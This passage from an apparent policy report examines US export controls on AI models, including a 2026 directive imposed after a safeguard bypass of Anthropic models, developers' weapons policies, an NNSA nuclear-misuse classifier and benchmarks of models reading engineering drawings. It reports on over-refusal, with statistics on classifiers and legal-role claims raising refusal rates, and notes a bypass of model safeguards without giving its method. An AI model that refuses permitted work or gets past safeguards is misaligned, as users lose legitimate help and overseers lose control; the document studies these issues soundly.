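Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, gives the government's side as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks says that the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable, and that the government acted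 only after Anthropic refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model.

Anthropic said the bypass had revealed only minor weaknesses in software. It later reported that several less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from Moonshot, could find the same weaknesses. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but the comparison was the right one because it measured what the bypass added to tools attackers already had. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said that BIS had not sent the letter to other departments for review and did not have to.

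Four members of Congress had asked about this in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had tested them all against one standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement withdrawn. Any developer would need these answers to avoid a similar requirement.

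The department relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Fable remained unavailable. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so a dispute about foreign access led to somewhat more over-refusal for all users, including Americans. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and quick notice of serious bypasses.

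### Is using a hosted model an export?

When someone in Paris uses Fable, her question goes to Anthropic's computers and they send back an answer, but the model's weights stay on those computers. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

BIS had previously treated this kind of access as outside its rules. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the BIS website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that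 BIS lacked this authority. The bill does not prove it, because legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency arguably already has.

A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, which raises a further difficulty. The Ohio engineer released her drawing when her colleague could read it on the screen. A Fable user sees only the model's answer, not its weights, architecture or source code. The June 2026 Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model. It cites BIS's 2016 explanation that theoretical or potential access to technology does not count as a release.

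The department could argue that answers eventually give away the model itself, because a rival can send a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the replies, a process called distillation. The essay responds by comparing the answers to a program's object code. An expert can sometimes work backwards from object code to the source code, yet giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. The comparison works well for foreigners in the United States but helps less with users in Paris, since sending object code abroad can still be an export. The better argument for those users is that Anthropic sends them no code at all.

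The letter's legal grounds were also an unusual basis for a worldwide ban. One was a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, which the department applied to every foreign person. The other was a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown considers it unprecedented to base a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds, but accepts that the concern about foreign military intelligence had some factual basis.

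The blog essay suggests that Anthropic might have escaped the EAR altogether because the regulations exclude widely disseminated software. This seems one of the essay's weaker points. The exclusion applies only to software that is public without restrictions on passing it on, and nobody outside the company could copy Fable, though many people could use it.

The essay also discusses sanctions law, which the Treasury Department already uses to stop companies from providing certain cloud services to Russia. Those rules show that the government can write explicit controls on remote services when it has the authority. But they come from a different statute, so they don't show that "export" has the same reach in the EAR.

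On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, asked a federal judge to cancel the directive. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company also planned to seek an injunction. The case was still open when the department lifted the controls a week later.

### Each answer as technology

Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein distinguished three things the department might be trying to control. Of these, the model's weights fit export law best, since they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. It would not affect ordinary users, who never receive the weights.

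The department might instead control dangerous outputs. Rozenshtein thinks the EAR's definition of technology arguably covers some of a model's answers. For example, he says, an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack could count as technology for the equipment or software used in the attack. He argues that to block all foreign access, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop such answers.

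The Harvard Law Review essay accepts that Rozenshtein's theory would solve the problem of release, because a user receives each answer, but argues that the directive did not use this theory. The letter named the two models, not their outputs, and did not specify which controlled items the outputs might help someone develop. Most of the outputs also did not exist yet, so the department was at best controlling potential access to them.

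This reply undermines the directive but not the Law Reform Institute's argument about outputs, which still holds even if the directive was unlawful. If Fable had given a foreign user an unpublished tolerance for a listed machine tool, the user would have read it as easily as the Canadian engineer read the drawing.

However, an answer can be technology without needing a licence, as the garden pump shows. To require a licence on the basis of the control list, the department would have to connect the answer to a listed item and show that the answer contains the "required" portion, like technologies D and E in the 400 MHz example. This is at least possible for a tolerance on a drawing, but it is hard to see how anyone could do it for a whole model, which is useful for almost everything and was not built for any listed item.

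### A whole model or a single answer

The directive and the Institute's argument would lead to very different controls.

| | Control of the whole model | Control of single answers |
|---|---|---|
| What needs a licence | Any use by a foreign person | An answer with controlled information, if the recipient's country requires a licence |
| What the company must find out | The user's nationality | The user's nationality, the classification of the answer, and whether the information is already public |
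| Main legal doubt | Whether remote use is an export | Whether the company exports an answer it did not choose |
| Typical mistake | Blocking harmless questions | Missing some controlled answers |

Controlling the whole model is much easier, which is why Anthropic could comply within hours, but it is also extremely wasteful. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government bodies in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. Some of them might have used the models to defend their own networks.

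There is still a serious argument for cutting off access. The Law Reform Institute worries that a foreign engineer could use a model as a consultant that revises designs, finds faults and explains each step. Even if no single reply contained controlled information, the replies together might give him as much help as the Intelsat reviewers gave China. A filter that judges each reply separately would miss this, but cutting off access would prevent it. A developer can get some of the same benefit, with fewer drawbacks, by judging the conversation as a whole.

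The choice between the two controls depends heavily on how reliable a filter has to be. If a single successful bypass were enough to justify withdrawing a model, no developer could keep one on the market, because nobody knows how to build a filter that can't be bypassed. Reddie and the Law Reform Institute both reject that standard. A more workable test would consider how much a bypass lets people do that they couldn't already do, and how easily they can repeat it. Anthropic proposed measures of this kind when it brought Fable back.

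A refusal boundary controls individual answers regardless of the user's nationality. The directive therefore offers little help in drawing one, since it applied only to foreigners, whatever they asked. The Institute's test is more relevant because it examined what the models produced. But its standard was the legal definition of technical data, under which the hole spacing on a trivial bracket can have the same status as part of a guidance system.

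### No official guidance on outputs

Neither the State Department nor the Commerce Department appears to have issued public guidance on model outputs by early December 2026, a year after the Law Reform Institute asked for it. The Commerce Department's newest AI rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect in November. It restricts exports of advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from certain countries. It also formally cancels a January 2025 rule, which the department had never enforced, that would have controlled some model weights.

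The rule concerns remote access to computing power, so it doesn't settle whether a person who asks a model a question receives an export. In July, Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on the release of advanced models. For now, he pointed to a June executive order that lets developers choose to show new models to the government before release. He added that companies now knew BIS had "tools" at its disposal if they declined.

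Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could list the models that concern it in a temporary category of the Commerce Control List, with technical thresholds that every developer could read. This would be fairer than private letters, but it would still be a control on models. If a foreign user uploaded a drawing, the developer would know whether its model was on the list but would still have to decide which questions about the drawing the model should answer.

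## Where AI developers draw the line: published policies and a nuclear classifier

Without official guidance on outputs, developers have written their own rules for what their models should answer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a usage policy, and Anthropic and OpenAI also publish longer documents on how their models should behave. The weapons rules in the usage policies don't mention drawings or blueprints, so whether they cover a diagram depends on what the user is doing with it.

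### What the usage policies prohibit

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits using its models to "develop, produce, modify, design, or test" weapons. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. The policy's list of activities resembles the ITAR's but leaves out repair and maintenance. A missile launcher's wiring diagram is technical data, yet the policy doesn't clearly forbid a mechanic from uploading one and asking for help with a fault. The policy is more specific about nuclear weapons, naming enrichment, the production of fissile material and the design of the device.

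The policy also forbids users from getting around "licensing or export controls" when they acquire or transfer weapons. In April, ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026) recorded a version that referred only to "regulatory controls". It is unclear whether the new wording, which concerns weapons, also covers a drawing of one. If it doesn't, a general ban on breaking the law probably does.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "weapons development, procurement, or use", including conventional weapons. Read literally, this would prohibit a hunter from asking which rifle to buy, whereas Anthropic prohibits only illegal purchases. The policies don't mention export law.

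OpenAI instead deals with export law in its contract with individual users. Its *Terms of Use* (2026) bar them from entering information that "requires a government license for release or export". An American engineer who uploaded the production drawing of the F-35 bracket would probably breach this term, even if she only wanted the spelling checked. The term doesn't specify a destination, so it is less clear whether it covers a dual-use drawing, which may need a licence for export to China but not to Canada.

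OpenAI's terms make users responsible for the model's output as well as their own input. But that contract doesn't bind the government. If officials accepted the Law Reform Institute's argument, they could still treat OpenAI as the exporter of an answer.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is the oldest of the three and the least specific. It bans illegal activities and incitement to violence without naming weapons or export law. Google's separate guidelines for its Gemini app list "guides for building weapons" among the outputs the model should avoid. The prohibited use policy lets Google decide whether to make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm, so a student can't count on getting one.

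### General facts and working instructions

The usage policies do not specify how much a model should explain. OpenAI (2025) addresses this in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should respond. Under the version of 27 October 2025, a model should not provide "detailed, actionable steps" for seriously harmful activities. If information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the model should give neutral facts but leave out step-by-step instructions, calculations or strategic insights that could increase the risk.

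OpenAI's example is methamphetamine. The model may describe the drug in general terms and name its chemical components, but it should not give quantities, temperatures or reaction times, even if the user's interest is historical. This distinction is similar to the one between the labelled diagram of the F-35 door and the dimensioned drawing of its bracket, since in both cases the numbers make the information usable.

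OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record two later updates to the Model Spec, in December 2025 and August 2026. Neither entry lists a change to the weapons rules, though both mention minor edits. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target, so a model may not yet follow it.

Anthropic's counterpart is the constitution it released for its Claude models in January 2026. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the constitution relies more on principles than fixed rules but keeps some absolute limits, including a ban on helping with biological weapons. Anthropic uses it in training to create example material and rank the model's responses, so it can affect an answer even if the user has never read the usage policy.

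| Document | Export law | Public availability | Explanation or working detail | The user's role or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage policy (November 2026) | Mentioned, for acquiring and transferring weapons | Not a stated reason to answer | Prohibits activities such as design, without a separate rule on explanations | Some users can apply for adjusted safeguards |
| OpenAI's usage policies (November 2026) | Only in the separate terms of use | Not mentioned | Not separated | Exceptions for approved partners |
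| OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2025) | Not part of its rules on dangerous information | No exception for it | Separated explicitly | A stated harmful purpose leads to refusal, but a good one doesn't unlock dangerous detail |
| Google's policy (December 2024) | Not mentioned by name | Not mentioned | Bans instructions for obtaining illegal goods | Possible exceptions for education, science and art |

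Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a user's stated purpose can determine whether the model should answer. The model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre if a user asks for it, but should refuse if the user adds that he is building the bomb and needs to buy enough explosive. The formula is in any school geometry book, so refusing barely reduces uplift. OpenAI's reason is that helping would implicitly endorse the plan.

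*Edler* and section 744.6 also make the user's purpose decisive for otherwise ordinary information, and BIS expects a licence applicant to explain exactly what the recipient will do. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, however, models should never ask about intent to decide whether to refuse. That rule is sensible for a chatbot, because a user could invent a harmless explanation without having to support it with documents, as a licence applicant must.

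### Content the user already has

The Model Spec makes an exception for dangerous content that the user has supplied. The model may translate, summarize, classify or reformat it, because someone who already has the content gains little from a new version and many simpler tools can do the same work. But it should not infer missing parts, add dangerous detail or correct instructions for a harmful activity.

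OpenAI illustrates the exception with a German translation and a list of names from an alumni directory, so applying it to a drawing takes some guesswork. Suppose a user uploads a sketch of an illegal homemade weapon and asks for help with each of the six diagram tasks.

| Task | Likely result under the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| Identify the object | Allowed, as classification |
| Read out labels and dimensions | Allowed, because everything is on the sheet |
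| Explain how it works | General facts only |
| Find faults | Refused |
| Fill in missing values | Refused |
| Convert the drawing into manufacturing instructions | Refused if the model has to add steps |

The Intelsat reviewers' comments would have crossed this line. OpenAI has reached a result similar to the State Department's, but its reasoning differs in that it considers what the model adds to the user's own material.

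The exception has a weakness, because users may have a document they don't understand. OpenAI is right that other tools can translate the words on the wiring diagram of a captured missile launcher, but a model may also be able to explain the symbols and match each label to a part. If an armed group disclosed its plans, the model should refuse under the separate rule on harmful intent, but if the group kept them hidden, the exception might allow the translation.

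### Availability and uplift

How export law treats information depends on whether it is public, while OpenAI's exception depends on whether the user already has it. The difference matters for old technical reports. The ITAR treat a report that has sat in a public library for forty years the same as an encyclopedia article, because both are public. But few people could find the one useful page in the report, and a model that found it for them would give them real help.

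OpenAI's first Model Spec, which The Verge's *OpenAI’s Model Spec outlines some basic rules for AI* covered in May 2024, raised the possibility of answering more freely when information was easy to find online. The October 2025 rules on dangerous information contain no such provision. Under these rules, a user may paste in a dangerous text for translation, but the model should not fetch the text from a link or a title. This restriction makes sense for a title, because finding the document is part of the help, but it makes less sense for a link, since anyone who has the link can copy the text in a few seconds.

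There is still a good argument for considering whether information is already public. If the first page of search results answers a question, refusing to answer it annoys honest users and barely delays anyone else. A model with a search tool can also check availability far more easily than it can estimate what a user knows. But a model that treats public availability as decisive, as the law usually does, would help with any collection of public facts, including one that took Howard Morland's skill to assemble.

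Both companies already reject that reasoning for personal information. OpenAI's models should not give out a person's private details even if those details are online. Anthropic prohibits combining personal data from several sources into profiles for sale or disclosure without the person's knowledge and agreement. Neither company's weapons rules have an equivalent clause on combining public sources, although the harm from weapons information could be much greater.

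### Lists of items and categories of harm

Export control lists name items, whereas usage policies name kinds of harm, so the word "weapons" in a usage policy isn't enough to classify the F-35 bracket. Anthropic states that its policy doesn't rule out whole industries, so a defence supplier can presumably use Claude for some work, but work on the bracket could be either allowed or prohibited.

Categories work better for things officials have not listed. Ron Fouchier's planned work on H7N9 bird flu fell outside the EU list that had covered his work on H5N1. Anthropic's policy would treat the two experiments alike, since it prohibits modifying any biological agent to change how easily it spreads. A category also doesn't go out of date when officials change a threshold.

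Anthropic also treats machine-ready files differently from the Commerce Department. If a model's output controls equipment without human approval and the equipment could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to stop the machine. This doesn't apply to a toolpath (the movements a machine tool follows) that a qualified person reviews first. The requirement is meant to prevent accidents rather than exports, and Anthropic's weapons rules still apply. A machinist's review would therefore make a toolpath for a pump impeller acceptable, but not one for a rifle receiver if Anthropic considered making the receiver to be weapons production.

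When a policy names only broad categories, someone else has to work out which requests are dangerous. Government scientists know this best for nuclear weapons, but secrecy laws prevent them from explaining it fully to an AI company.

### Building the nuclear classifier

Anthropic got around this problem by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for US nuclear weapons. In April 2024, NNSA experts began trying to get sensitive nuclear information out of the model Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret computing environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet too.

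After about a year of testing, the two sides began to build a safeguard. The NNSA had to keep some of its knowledge classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic describes how they worked within both limits:

1. The NNSA drew up a list of risk indicators that separate conversations about developing nuclear weapons from those about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it.
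2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Using example prompts from the NNSA, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some harmless.
4. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the NNSA the results.
5. The NNSA checked the scores against the correct labels. Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

An indicator can be useful to someone who doesn't know the reason for it. A museum could tell its guards to watch for visitors who photograph the hinges of one display case, without explaining what is wrong with the hinges, but a clever guard would guess that they are a weak point. The indicators could reveal secrets in the same way, which may be why Anthropic's announcement doesn't include them. Without them, outsiders can't check whether the line is in the right place.

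A government classification officer decides whether a piece of information is Restricted Data, while the classifier assesses whether a conversation looks like an attempt to develop a weapon. The classifier could therefore flag a conversation in which no single answer was secret.

### What the test figures show

Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025, the same day Axios published *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). In preliminary tests, the classifier labelled 96.2% of prompts correctly. It caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, so all of its errors were concerning prompts it missed.

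If only concerning prompts produced errors, these percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were concerning. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. A set of 300 would have had about 220 concerning prompts and 80 harmless ones.

Eighty harmless conversations are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would still have about a 45% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. Yet a 1% rate could cause a lot of trouble in use. If 100,000 people discussed nuclear subjects with a model and ten of them were trying to develop a weapon, the classifier would catch nine or ten of those, but it would also flag about 1,000 students, engineers and newspaper readers.

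Repeated testing and refinement may also have inflated the score, if the final prompts resembled those Anthropic had used to improve the classifier. The harmless prompts were also artificial, and real users' prompts were messier.

### False alarms in use

When Anthropic tried the classifier on real conversations, the classifier wrongly flagged some discussions of events in the Middle East. The news had made nuclear weapons a common subject, and people who were only following the news used some of the same words as people with harmful intentions.

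Anthropic corrected these mistakes with what it calls hierarchical summarization, a second step that reviews several flagged conversations together. The added context showed that the users were discussing current events. Conversations that had looked dangerous individually looked harmless as a group, which is the reverse of secrecy by compilation.

This correction suits monitoring better than refusal. Anthropic described the classifier as an experimental addition that monitored a percentage of Claude's traffic, so a flag seems to have led to further review rather than an immediate block. A reader of the news who was flagged by mistake might never have known. If the classifier had blocked answers immediately, a later review would have come too late to prevent the refusal. A developer that used the same tool to block answers would therefore need far fewer false alarms.

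In use, the classifier caught some deliberately dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know the company had switched it on. This is better evidence than the artificial test because nobody wrote those prompts to suit the classifier. But the testers were trying to provoke the model, and a careful engineer from a weapons programme would probably ask more ordinary questions.

Anthropic said it would share the method with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so other developers could build similar tools with the NNSA. Anthropic later cited the classifier as a past joint project when it announced a wider partnership with the Department of Energy.

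The method could work for other subjects in which officials know the warning signs but can't explain them. It would be much harder to extend to the whole Munitions List. Nuclear weapons are a narrow subject that ordinary users seldom discuss in technical detail. The list covers thousands of parts that look like civilian ones, so no set of indicators would easily separate a question about the F-35 bracket from one about a cupboard hinge.

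### Verifying users

An exporter normally knows who the recipient is, but a chatbot's developer often has to set the same threshold for a virologist and an anonymous stranger who ask the same question. Trusted-access programmes are meant to solve this by checking who users are and giving some of them fuller answers.

Anthropic's usage policy acknowledges that real-time safeguards may block people who have broken no rule. Users in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards through the company's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program. These programs reduce over-refusal without necessarily changing what the policy prohibits. A verified laboratory would still need further permission to make a virus more contagious. Anthropic can also agree on different restrictions in its contracts with government customers.

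OpenAI's exceptions change the rule itself. The company considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. Each approval covers only that partner, use and set of conditions. An export licence works in much the same way. OpenAI has also expanded access to its GPT-Rosalind model for selected US government and allied partners working on public health and biodefence.

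These programmes allow the kind of selective release that Enemark proposed for findings like Fouchier's. A developer can also stop further answers by withdrawing a user's access.

But checking who someone is doesn't show what he will do. John Reece Roth, the professor convicted over the drone contract, would have passed almost any test of identity and expertise. Someone could also steal a verified user's password or get that user to ask the model a question for him. A developer therefore has to keep monitoring verified accounts, and should limit the fuller answers to the work each user described.

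Verification also favours people backed by institutions. A large university can supply references and a compliance office, but a retired engineer or a two-person company may have neither. Zhang and Henderson made a similar complaint about private talks between AI companies and nuclear officials. The fairest remedy would be to publish the criteria, give reasons for each refusal and let applicants appeal, as licensing agencies often do. Applicants would still have to tell a private company about unpublished research, and some will reasonably prefer a weaker answer to disclosing it.

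For most drawings, the burden of verifying users would outweigh the benefit. A machinist shouldn't have to prove his identity to ask about a bearing, and if he had to, he would probably use another company's model instead. Verification makes more sense for a few subjects, such as dangerous pathogens, where the developer would otherwise refuse nearly everyone.

A programme designed to prevent harm would not necessarily satisfy export law either, because it might verify that a user works in a respected virology laboratory without recording the user's citizenship. Checking passports could have let Anthropic keep serving Americans under the June 2026 directive, but it would not show whether a user can be trusted with a pathogen.

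## What models can read from engineering drawings, and how they refuse images

A refusal policy for drawings matters only where a model could otherwise do the task. As of late 2026, models can name most ordinary parts and read most printed dimensions, but they are much less reliable at working out how the pieces of a drawing fit together. They are improving quickly, so a developer shouldn't leave a gap in its policy on the assumption that the model would fail.

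DesignQA, an early test from 2024, has 1,451 questions about engineering requirements and whether designs meet them. Later tests cover many more kinds of drawing, but none exactly matches the six diagram tasks.

### Naming parts and reading dimensions

In *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra computer models of 12 mechanical parts and a list of ten possible names. It classified all 12 correctly, in no more than four minutes each. When the researchers withheld the list and switched off web search, it mistook a quick-disconnect coupling, which joins two hoses, for a check valve, which lets fluid flow only one way. It had found the spring and valve inside the coupling, but took that mechanism's purpose for the purpose of the whole part.

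It had more trouble with the details of a part. When asked to list the holes, slots and other machined features in six models, it got three completely right. In one complex model, it mistook the outside of a cylinder for a hole.

In *MechVQA*, Kou, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested how well models read flat drawings. They collected 3,281 mechanical drawings from textbooks, handbooks and design websites, and produced 20,778 questions about them. They kept about a tenth of the questions for testing and used most of the rest to train their own small model, MechVL. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on six of the ten question types.

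| Type of question | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | MechVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and tables | 97.7 | 93.2 | 97.7 |
| Dimensions and annotations | 87.7 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| Structure of a part | 52.1 | 79.2 | 83.3 |
| Geometric calculation | 73.6 | 73.6 | 76.8 |
| Matching different views | 58.0 | 60.0 | 64.0 |
| Detecting anomalies | 78.4 | 71.0 | 86.9 |

The models did best when the answer was printed on the sheet. All three struggled to match views, such as recognising that a circle in the front view and two parallel lines in the side view are the same hole. The scores may be somewhat too high because many reference answers came from agreement among strong AI models, and because the drawings were public, so some may have been in the models' training data.

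Complete sheets are harder for models to read. *LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models with 377 questions about 107 full drawings of machines, buildings and transport projects, and counted an answer as correct only if every essential detail was right. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 52.65% across the three fields and 58.81% on the mechanical drawings. In a sample of errors, only 12.1% came from misreading a label, number or symbol, while 47.3% came from mistakes about how things were related, such as which parts were connected or which views showed the same object.

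Some of this weakness is easy to reduce. When the researchers added four overlapping close-ups to the image of the whole sheet, the average score of four models rose from 36% to 49%. An AI agent that can zoom in on a drawing may therefore read it considerably better than its score on a single-attempt test suggests.

### Circuits and piping diagrams

Models can name the components in a circuit far more reliably than they can trace the wires between them. *Circuit-MLLM* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests both skills using a benchmark built from a collection of 12,000 public schematics. GPT-5.1 identified component types correctly 96% of the time, but when it had to list everything connected to a component, its list was exactly right only 30% of the time. A much smaller model that the researchers trained specially for circuits got the list exactly right 57% of the time.

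GPT-5.6, a newer model than GPT-5.1, shows a smaller version of the same gap. In *Knossos and Ariadne*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated 19,200 artificial diagrams of six kinds, from food webs to circuits, and kept 1,200 for testing. GPT-5.6 scored 96.8% for finding the labelled elements and 81.1% for finding the connections between them. Both figures are F1 scores, which penalize missed and invented items. A small model they trained on the other diagrams reached 91.6% on connections.

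The mistakes are often simple. *VLM-CAD* (2026) tested four general models on 122 visually noisy schematics and reports that they commonly mistook two crossing wires for a junction or miscounted transistors in parallel. A single false junction can change what a circuit does. *AMSbench* (2025) had already found that models could predict local connections fairly well but could not reconstruct the complete list of connections.

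Engineers can work around the problem by giving the tracing to a specialised program, as the VLM-CAD system does, and leaving the general model to reason about the result. *SINA* (2026) uses a separate detector to find the components, with an F1 score of 96.47% on 75 schematics, before a general model writes the final circuit description. A developer that tests its model alone may therefore underestimate what a user could achieve by combining it with such tools.

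There is less evidence on piping and instrumentation diagrams, which show the pipes, valves, tanks and sensors of a chemical plant. According to *From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs* (2026), early studies found that general models gave inconsistent or physically impossible readings when no other data constrained them. In *Talking like Piping and Instrumentation Diagrams (P&IDs)*, Alimin, Schulze Balhorn and colleagues (2025) describe a system that answers questions from a structured file of how the equipment is connected, instead of from the picture. A plant's owner is likely to have such a file, unlike someone with only a photograph of the diagram.

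### Explaining, checking and completing a design

*MechReason* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) tested explanation with questions based on mechanical engineering papers. One question includes several diagrams and charts and asks why the force in a polishing process stays steady as the process gets hotter. The best model answered 62.89% of the 2,263 test questions correctly. Many of the images were charts, photographs or microscope pictures, so the score measures engineering reasoning more than the ability to read drawings. Explaining how an ordinary water pump works should be much easier.

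The anomaly questions in MechVQA come closest to testing whether a model can find faults in a drawing. For some of them, experts removed a necessary dimension or inserted a wrong one, much like the invented pump drawing that puts a 16 mm shaft into a 15 mm hole. Gemini 3 Pro, which is about a year old, answered 78% of these questions correctly. That is accurate enough to help someone who can check the answer, but not to replace an inspector.

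Filling in missing values is harder to test because there may be no single right answer. Zou and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 12 written descriptions of parts and assemblies, six of which described only what the object had to do. It chose the dimensions and built the computer models. All 12 met the researchers' list of requirements, and 11 were geometrically valid solids. But the researchers also found gaps and missing mechanical connections that the list didn't cover, so an object that passed might not have worked.

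### From a drawing to a computer model

No test here goes from a drawing to a finished part, but Chen, Xia and Mao (2026) cover an important step in *Parametric CAD Bench v3*. They gave 13 AI systems 40 engineering drawings and asked for editable models in FreeCAD, a computer-aided design (CAD) program. Claude Opus 5.5, working through Anthropic's coding agent, scored 84.66%. The older Claude Opus 5 scored 62.64% with the same agent, 22 points lower.

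Opus 5.5's 85% is an average score, not the share of drawings it got right. The score gives partial credit for the model's shape and for its dimensions, and it falls to zero if either is bad enough. On 34 of the 40 drawings, no system earned a perfect score. The three authors work for gNucleus AI, a company in this field that also wrote the grading program, but they have published the tasks and results for others to inspect.

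By default, the grading program accepts a dimension within 1% of the correct value. For the 8 mm holes in the imaginary F-35 bracket, that would allow an error of 0.08 mm either way, but the production drawing allows a total variation of only 0.015 mm. A high score therefore doesn't show that the finished part would fit.

Zou and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra eight sets of drawings and found problems with fit. It produced valid solids for six, taking between 25 and 68 minutes on each set. Three of the sets showed several parts that had to fit together. The parts GPT-6 Astra produced could be assembled for one of these sets, overlapped for another, and lacked necessary structures for the third.

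These results are better than a developer might expect from older ones. In May 2026, *CADBench* (2026) concluded from 18,000 samples that general models "remain far from reliable" at rebuilding objects as CAD programs. *BenchCAD* (2026), with 17,900 programs for 106 families of industrial parts, found that models missed local details and made poor edits. But CADBench used scans and rendered images, and its general models couldn't check and correct their work, so progress doesn't explain all of the difference.

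A CAD model of a metal part is not a set of manufacturing instructions, but ordinary software can prepare a CAD model of a plastic part for a 3D printer in minutes. So a developer that wants to withhold help with manufacturing a weapon can't treat converting a drawing to CAD as harmless.

### The present floor of reliability

The best models still make mistakes that a child might notice. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but on average they passed only 85.8% of the groups when they had to get all four variants right four times each. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92.4%.

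Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. The models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of their wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%. Reading an engineering drawing depends on the same skills, such as following a line from a dimension to the edge it measures or counting the bolt holes in a flange. More thinking time helped little with vision. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its score rose by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3.1 on vision tasks.

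At least one model had already answered each question wrong while the researchers were writing the test, so these figures exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary use. *HumanSightBench* (2026) supports the general finding, though, reporting consistent weaknesses on its 2,876 visual questions, which people find easy.

A model's mistakes in reading drawings do little to prevent misuse. In 40% of the cases that Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. An experienced machinist would probably notice and correct one misplaced hole, so he could still get most of the benefit of a dangerous answer. A student with a harmless drawing might miss the error and waste a piece of metal.

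### Refusing harmless requests

Most of these tests measure whether a model can answer a question, not whether it should. Kelly and colleagues did count refusals, and only Anthropic's models refused any of their harmless questions. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of attempts and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 on 0.6%. These rates, which combine questions with and without images, are low, but the questions were not designed to look dangerous. A drawing of a pressure vessel, or of a connector shaped like a detonator, might cause many more refusals.

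Other researchers have written harmless requests that look dangerous. XSTest contains 250 of them, and models often refused these because of particular words, regardless of what the request meant. OR-Bench contains 80,000. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud et al., 2026) used part of OR-Bench in October 2026 to test whether models refuse less often when users explain who they are.

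The study tested four small models that a law firm could run on its own computers: Llama 3.1, Gemma 4, Qwen 3 and Apertus. Each received 1,000 harmless requests on subjects such as violence and crime, with and without an opening sentence in which the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or legal counsel at a national supreme court. The claims raised refusal rates by a factor of two to 20 in every model except Qwen 3, which refused only 21 requests without the claim and showed no significant difference with it.

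The researchers then tested the models on real text, 1,652 paragraphs from criminal judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. In English, Llama 3.1 refused 18.8% of them when the user stated no role and 69.0% when the user claimed to work for a supreme court. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 hardly refused any in either case. A law firm could therefore avoid most of the problem by choosing a different model.

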